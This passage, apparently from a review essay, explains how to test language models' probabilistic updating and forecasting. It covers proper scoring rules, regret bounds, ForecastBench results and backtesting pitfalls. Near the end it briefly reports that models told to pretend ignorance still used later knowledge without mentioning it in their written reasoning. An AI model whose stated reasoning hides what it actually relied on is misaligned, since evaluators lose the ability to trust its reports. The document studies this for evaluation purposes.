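Without seeds, the probabilities settled at values much worse than the model's ordinary answer, so it is hard to regard them as the model's true belief. Five seeds restored the accuracy but worsened the calibration. Fine-tuning gave the best calibration on the kind of question used for training, but on a set of exam questions it worsened the calibration of answers with five seeds for both Llama and a second model, OLMo 3 7B. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee good calibration.

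The settling may have a simple explanation. Suppose a model ignores the question after a few answers and copies the frequencies in its own list. With three As and one B, it gives A a probability of 0.75. That rises to 0.8 after another A and falls to 0.6 after a B, so the expected probability after the next answer is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. The model therefore passes the test perfectly just by copying. Kim and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the model uses its earlier answers as information about how uncertain it was.

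Fine-tuning a model to keep its probabilities steady also makes steady probabilities a weaker sign that it combines evidence correctly.

### Systems that pass without learning

A system that always assigns red a probability of 0.6, whatever the evidence, passes every test in this section. Its answer doesn't depend on order, batching, repetition, wording or irrelevant facts, and its expected probability after the next observation, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, equals its current 0.6. A system that copies observed frequencies passes the order test and the self-generated test. The two systems correspond to Carnap's λ = ∞ and λ = 0, and every value in between passes too. The tests were meant to accept any prior, so they also accept priors that no sensible person would hold.

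Long continuations can help detect some of these systems, because they show both what a system expects and how uncertain it is. The system that moves from 0.6 to 0.65 or 0.525 gives its current estimate the weight of seven observations. If it keeps updating in that way, the share of red will settle near 40% in some continuations and near 80% in others, with a standard deviation across continuations of about 17 percentage points. If a system is stuck at 0.6, all its continuations will settle near 60%.

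Falck and colleagues used this spread to check whether models become less uncertain as they are given more data. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given little data.

However, the evaluator again needs a reference model, or at least a range of them, to judge whether a spread is too wide or too narrow. Suppose fifty parts in a row have passed inspection and a system's continuations all still have a pass rate near one half. The system has passed the self-generated test, but that rate is inconsistent with every λ from 2 to 10.

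## Scoring updates against what happened

Suppose a system has seen fifty parts in a row pass inspection and still expects half of the rest to fail. An evaluator can show that this expectation is wrong by asking the system to forecast the next fifty inspections and comparing its forecasts with the results. She doesn't need to agree with the system on a prior, but she needs a scoring rule that gives it no reason to report anything other than its credence.

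### Scores that reward honest reports

Two scores are widely used for this. The Brier score, which He and colleagues compared with their Martingale Score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. A forecast of 0.7 gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a logarithmic score of 0.36 nats if the event happens, and 0.49 and 1.20 nats if it doesn't.

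*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster's expected penalty, calculated from her own beliefs, is lowest when she reports those beliefs. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls the Brier and logarithmic scores the most popular strictly proper rules.

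Suppose a forecaster's credence is 0.7. If she reports it, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 instead, it rises to 0.25. In general, reporting x when the credence is p adds (x − p)² to the expected Brier score and the KL divergence between the two to the expected logarithmic score. Absolute error doesn't work because it rewards exaggeration. She does best by reporting 1, which gives an expected error of 0.30, compared with 0.42 if she reports 0.7. Accuracy, the share of questions on which a forecaster leaned the right way, treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

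A score means little on its own, because some questions are easier than others. If 5% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without any skill. If half of them happen, always saying 50% scores 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with a base-rate forecast. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with fifty questions about events that happen 5% of the time and fifty about events that happen half the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event but knows only the base rate for the other questions averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for rare events but lowers the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The logarithmic score gives rare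 events somewhat more weight, but it becomes infinite if a system gives zero probability to something that happens.

### Scoring the change

To score an update, the evaluator scores the system's credences on the same question before and after it sees the evidence, then takes the difference. Suppose a system moves from 0.3 to 0.6 and the event happens. Its Brier score drops from 0.49 to 0.16, an improvement of 0.33, and its logarithmic score improves by ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69 nats. If the event doesn't happen, the same update worsens the Brier score by 0.27 and the logarithmic score by 0.56 nats.

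If a system moves from 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.6 is the right posterior, the event still fails to happen 40% of the time, and in those cases the update makes the score worse. On average the update improves the Brier score by 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.09 points, and the log score by 0.19 nats.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) gives a real case of an update in the wrong direction. A forecasting agent, a language model that searches the web and revises a probability, had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run it started at 5%, then moved to 65% after finding that the US president had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. WorldAtlas didn't display the name in time, so the update worsened the agent's Brier score by 0.42, even though the news was genuine and did point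 towards yes.

The evaluator therefore needs many questions. For correct updates from 0.3 to 0.6, the gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.29, so she needs about 43 independent questions before the average gain of 0.09 is twice its standard error. She needs far more to check whether the updates were the right size. A system that moves to 0.5 when it should move to 0.6 loses only 0.01 on average, and she would need nearly 400 questions to detect that.

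The gain also depends on the system's starting credence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 should raise a credence from 50% to 90%, or from 90% to 98.8%. If the event happens, the system that started at 50% gains 0.24 Brier points and the one that started at 90% gains 0.01, though both updated perfectly. An evaluator who knows the likelihoods can avoid this problem by comparing each system's posterior with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the same starting credence.

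### Judging only the forecasts and the outcomes

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecaster only by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. Under this "prequential principle" (from "predictive" and "sequential"), it doesn't matter how the forecaster arrived at its numbers or what it would have forecast if events had gone differently. An evaluator who accepts the principle doesn't need access to a system's prior, likelihoods or internal activity. She is still testing its updating, because when a system forecasts a series of events one at a time, every forecast after the first is a posterior given all the outcomes so far.

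The production line shows how this works. Reasoners with different values of Carnap's λ forecast whether each of ten parts will pass, and the evaluator adds up their logarithmic scores:

| Reasoner | Total loss if all ten pass | Total loss if five pass and five fail |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 2.40 nats | 7.93 nats |
| λ = 10 | 4.53 nats | 7.29 nats |
| Infinite λ | 6.93 nats | 6.93 nats |

A reasoner's total log score is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence, so the difference between two totals is a log likelihood ratio. If all ten parts pass, the prior with λ = 2 is ahead of the one with λ = 10 by 2.1 nats, because it gave that sequence about eight times the probability. If half of them fail, λ = 10 is ahead by 0.6 nats. We can therefore use the results to compare how well the two priors suited this line, even though logic doesn't determine which one to start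 from.

A drawback of this principle is that a lucky guesser and a careful reasoner get the same score if they issue the same forecasts. An evaluator who wants to know how a system would have responded to different evidence has to go back to questions with invented evidence, where she can test every possible result.

### The best of a class of models

To decide whether a total loss is too high, the evaluator can compare it with the loss of the best model in a chosen class. Statisticians call the difference regret. Suppose she has eight rival models of the line. A Bayesian could start with a weight of 1/8 on each model, forecast with their weighted average, and update the weights by Bayes' rule after every part. This mixture gives any sequence of outcomes the average of the eight models' probabilities, which is at least 1/8 of the best model's probability. Its total loss can therefore exceed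 the best model's by at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats. This bound holds for any number of parts and any sequence of outcomes, and it requires no assumption about what makes parts fail.

With unequal weights, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a model with starting weight w by at most ln(1/w), which is 4.6 nats for a weight of 1%. An evaluator can therefore accept many priors and still fail a system. A system whose total loss is 30 nats above the best model's could be a Bayesian mixture of those eight models only if it gave the best one a starting weight below one in ten trillion.

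A similar bound holds for some infinite classes. Over n parts, the reasoner with λ = 2 loses at most ln(n + 1) nats to the best fixed pass rate chosen in hindsight. If a thousand parts all pass, it loses 6.9 nats, while the reasoner with λ = 10 loses about 25.

How much low regret shows depends on how good the models in the comparison class are. If the machine works better on some days than on others but all eight models treat the parts as independent, a system can match the best model without detecting the pattern. A system can also beat all eight while updating badly if it starts with relevant information that the models leave out.

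### When priors wear off

If two systems see enough of the same evidence, the difference between their priors may stop mattering. How soon depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose one system starts with a credence of 0.5, another starts at 0.01, and all the observations point the same way:

| | Started at 0.5 | Started at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| After ten observations with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 0.99998 | 0.998 |
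| After ten observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 | 0.72 | 0.026 |

With the weaker evidence, the system that started at 0.01 would need 97 such observations to reach 0.99. Real observations also conflict. A signal that is right 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3, but five out of twenty will typically point the wrong way, so it takes about twenty to move a system as far as ten that all point the right way. For signals with a ratio of 1.1, it takes about 210. The gap between the two systems in log odds stays the same, since each observation adds the same amount to both. Their probabilities converge only because the same gap in log odds is a smaller difference in probability near 1.

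Bayesians often appeal to general convergence theorems. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who watch the same endless stream of data will, with probability 1, come to agree in their predictions of its entire future, provided neither gives zero probability to anything the other gives positive probability. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related result for credences in the sentences of a formal language. If the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds, a reasoner's credence in each sentence tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. This also happens with probability 1, but that probability is the reasoner's own, so the theorem guarantees nothing for someone who gave the actual world zero probability.

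Neither theorem limits how much evidence may be needed, and an evaluation ends after ten or a hundred pieces. The condition on zero probabilities is also stricter than it looks, because it applies to infinite sequences. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and another is certain of 70%, both give some probability to every finite run of tosses. But each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other expects, and their forecasts never change.

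People who disagree about a source's reliability can even move apart as they read the same reports. Suppose one reader thinks a newspaper's reports are right 60% of the time and another thinks 40%. Both start out 50% confident in a claim and then read ten independent reports that support it. The first ends at 98% and the second at 2%. Most forecasting tests also consist of separate questions, such as one about a war and another about an election, with only a few news items for each, so the priors matter again for each question.

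### How well language models forecast

ForecastBench, from which Filbry and colleagues took material for Dutch books, is designed mainly to score forecasts against events (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A program generates and regularly updates a set of 1,000 questions whose answers nobody knows when a system submits its forecasts. For comparison, the designers asked members of the public and superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to forecast 200 of the questions.

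Some questions come from prediction markets, and others ask whether a figure in a database, such as a share price, will rise. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard adjusts scores for difficulty and puts them on a scale from 0% to 100%, where an uninformed guess scores 50%. Murphy gives the basic formula as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a Brier score of 0.10 becomes 68%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute expected models to catch up around November 2026. Its July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several systems. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those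 from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. However, the comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical extrapolation, which it says grows less reliable over time.

Direct contests had similar results. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time in September 2026.

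These scores are impressive, but they measure only the accuracy of a system's final forecasts, not how it reached them. Murphy's agent scored 83.8% on 200 market questions, but its prompt included the market price, which alone scored 81.5%, and the difference could be due to chance. An agent that started from the price and ignored every search result would have scored almost as well. On questions from databases, where the agent had only base rates to start from, it scored 62.7%, clearly better than the 58.3% for the base rates alone.

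*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares forecasts made at different times before a question resolved. Some models beat the market long before resolution, but the market was the most accurate shortly before it. We would expect this if the models took in late news more slowly than traders did.

### The same question before and after the news

A few recent experiments score a system twice on each question. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) compares the first and last beliefs of two research agents. The names PPO and GRPO refer to the reinforcement-learning methods that trained them:

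| Agent and questions | Brier score of first belief | Brier score of last belief |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 229 from ForecastBench | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| PPO, 53 from FutureX | 0.153 | 0.133 |
| PPO, 126 from Polymarket-Sim | 0.177 | 0.147 |
| GRPO, ForecastBench | 0.176 | 0.183 |

The PPO agent's research clearly helped it. The GRPO agent's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but it did not become more accurate. It also started from a better score, so it had less room to improve.

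One of the PPO agent's mistakes shows how a false background assumption can spoil an update. The question was whether a price would reach $188 in a given week. The agent found a daily high of $189.33 and put the probability at 98%, then discovered that only prices after the market's creation counted.

Murphy ran a more controlled comparison by giving different methods the same stored search results for 80 questions. The priors alone had a Brier score of about 0.136, which improved to 0.088 when the language model revised its own probability. Murphy also applied Bayes' rule explicitly, using a model's ratings from 0 to 10 of how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. The best version reached only 0.117, even though he tuned the weight on the evidence using the same 80 questions. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a model's rule of thumb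 can beat exact calculation from its own likelihoods. The ratings were only a rough substitute for likelihoods, so the result is not evidence against Bayes' rule.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, judge a model's updates against those of the Metaculus crowd rather than against outcomes. They argue that scoring an update against the final answer requires a model to be an oracle and penalises it for justified uncertainty. Using 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and dated news items, they compared how far each model's forecast moved with how far the crowd's had moved. The six open models they tested, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, moved much less than the crowd. When the models had to state probabilities, the direction of their updates (up, down or no change) matched the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases. When one of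 the larger models was asked for the direction alone, it matched the crowd's 49% of the time.

Their objection is sound for a single question, as the WorldAtlas case shows. It is weaker for an average over many questions, because the correct posterior scores best in expectation under a proper scoring rule. The crowd is also an imperfect standard. Its forecast moved in response to everything that happened between the two dates, while in the main test the model saw only one headline, so a smaller shift may have been right. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse for small updates, yet the test counted a model as disagreeing if its answer stayed the same while the crowd moved by three percentage points.

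Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, did use outcomes. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 40 settled questions, each in four versions ranging from no background to a full briefing, and measured how much probability the models gave to the true answer at each level. That probability rose from 52% to 69% when the language model that wrote the briefings had the answer, but only to 57% when it didn't. The writer had instructions not to reveal the answer, and an audit found explicit leaks in under 2% of the material, so most of the difference must have come from something subtler. The informed writer may have selected stronger evidence for the true side, or the uninformed briefings may have been weak because the decisive facts emerged late. In either case, someone who doesn't know the outcome should prepare the evidence.

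Jenkins and Cardei summarise each model's progress by the average slope across the four levels. They prove that if the probability of the true answer never falls from one level to the next, the slope can't exceed 0.4 times the distance between the starting probability and 1. The maximum slope is therefore 0.2 for a model that starts at 0.5 and 0.04 for one that starts at 0.9. Taking the starting forecast into account made the statistical link between a model's early progress and its final Brier score about three times as strong. With the fair briefings, though, the slopes were too small to rank the seven models.

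Another fault of the slope is that exaggerated updates would make it steeper. It relies on the probability given to the true answer, which is 1 minus the absolute error and not a proper score. A model with a credence of 0.7 gives the true answer an average probability of 0.58 if it reports honestly and 0.70 if it claims certainty. An evaluator should use Brier or logarithmic gains instead.

### Calibration without knowledge

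Forecasters often advertise their calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how it contributes to the Brier score:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate more frequent events from less frequent ones. Uncertainty depends only on how balanced the outcomes are. Suppose half of all events happen. A forecaster who always says 50% has perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.25. Another says 90% for events that happen 80% of the time and 10% for events that happen 20% of the time. Her score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17, so she is miscalibrated but much more informative than the first forecaster.

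Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%. If a front-runner wins, she looks worse calibrated, because 20% of her 10% forecasts came true, but her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the events, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the outcomes to defeat it. The forecaster keeps a record of how often the event happened at each probability it has forecast. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a 40% forecast and too rarely on days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster then picks between 40% and 50% at random, in proportions that balance the two errors. Rain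 worsens the 40% record and improves the 50% record, and a dry day does the reverse, so on average the opponent gains nothing from either.

The forecaster has to choose at random because the opponent could otherwise predict each forecast, making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Alvaro Sandroni later extended the result well beyond calibration. He showed that if a test on a finite record almost always passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, whatever those are, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with high probability.

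There is no sign that language models follow such a strategy, but the theorem means that a good calibration chart is not proof of knowledge, let alone of correct updating. The evaluator should compare systems with each other and with a base-rate forecast on the same events, because an ignorant forecaster cannot guarantee that it will beat an informed one.

### Leaked answers and slow ones

Waiting for events to happen delays scoring. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, and a question about the next decade can't be used to score a system this year. Many researchers therefore use backtesting, which means testing the system on past events while trying to keep the answers from it. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways backtesting fails.

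Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. If an evaluator in 2025 includes only settled questions, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no. She would not have turned 100 until 2026. Searches with a date limit can also leak information from after the cutoff. A search for Wuhan limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

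Telling a system to forget everything after a given date doesn't help much. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models this instruction on 477 questions. A 52% performance gap remained between pretended and true ignorance, and the models used what they knew even when they never mentioned it in their written reasoning.

Leaks of the answer distort a before-and-after test in both directions. If the system already has the answer, its first forecast is too good and the news seems to add nothing. If the answer has leaked only into the news, the update looks better than it is.

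Scores can also mislead when the forecast events share a cause. Suppose many questions depend on an election that is a toss-up. A system that honestly answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each. One that bets on a winner and answers 90% or 10% gets either 0.01 or 0.81 on each. That averages a much worse 0.41, but the system has an even chance of getting the best score. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event can decide every result.
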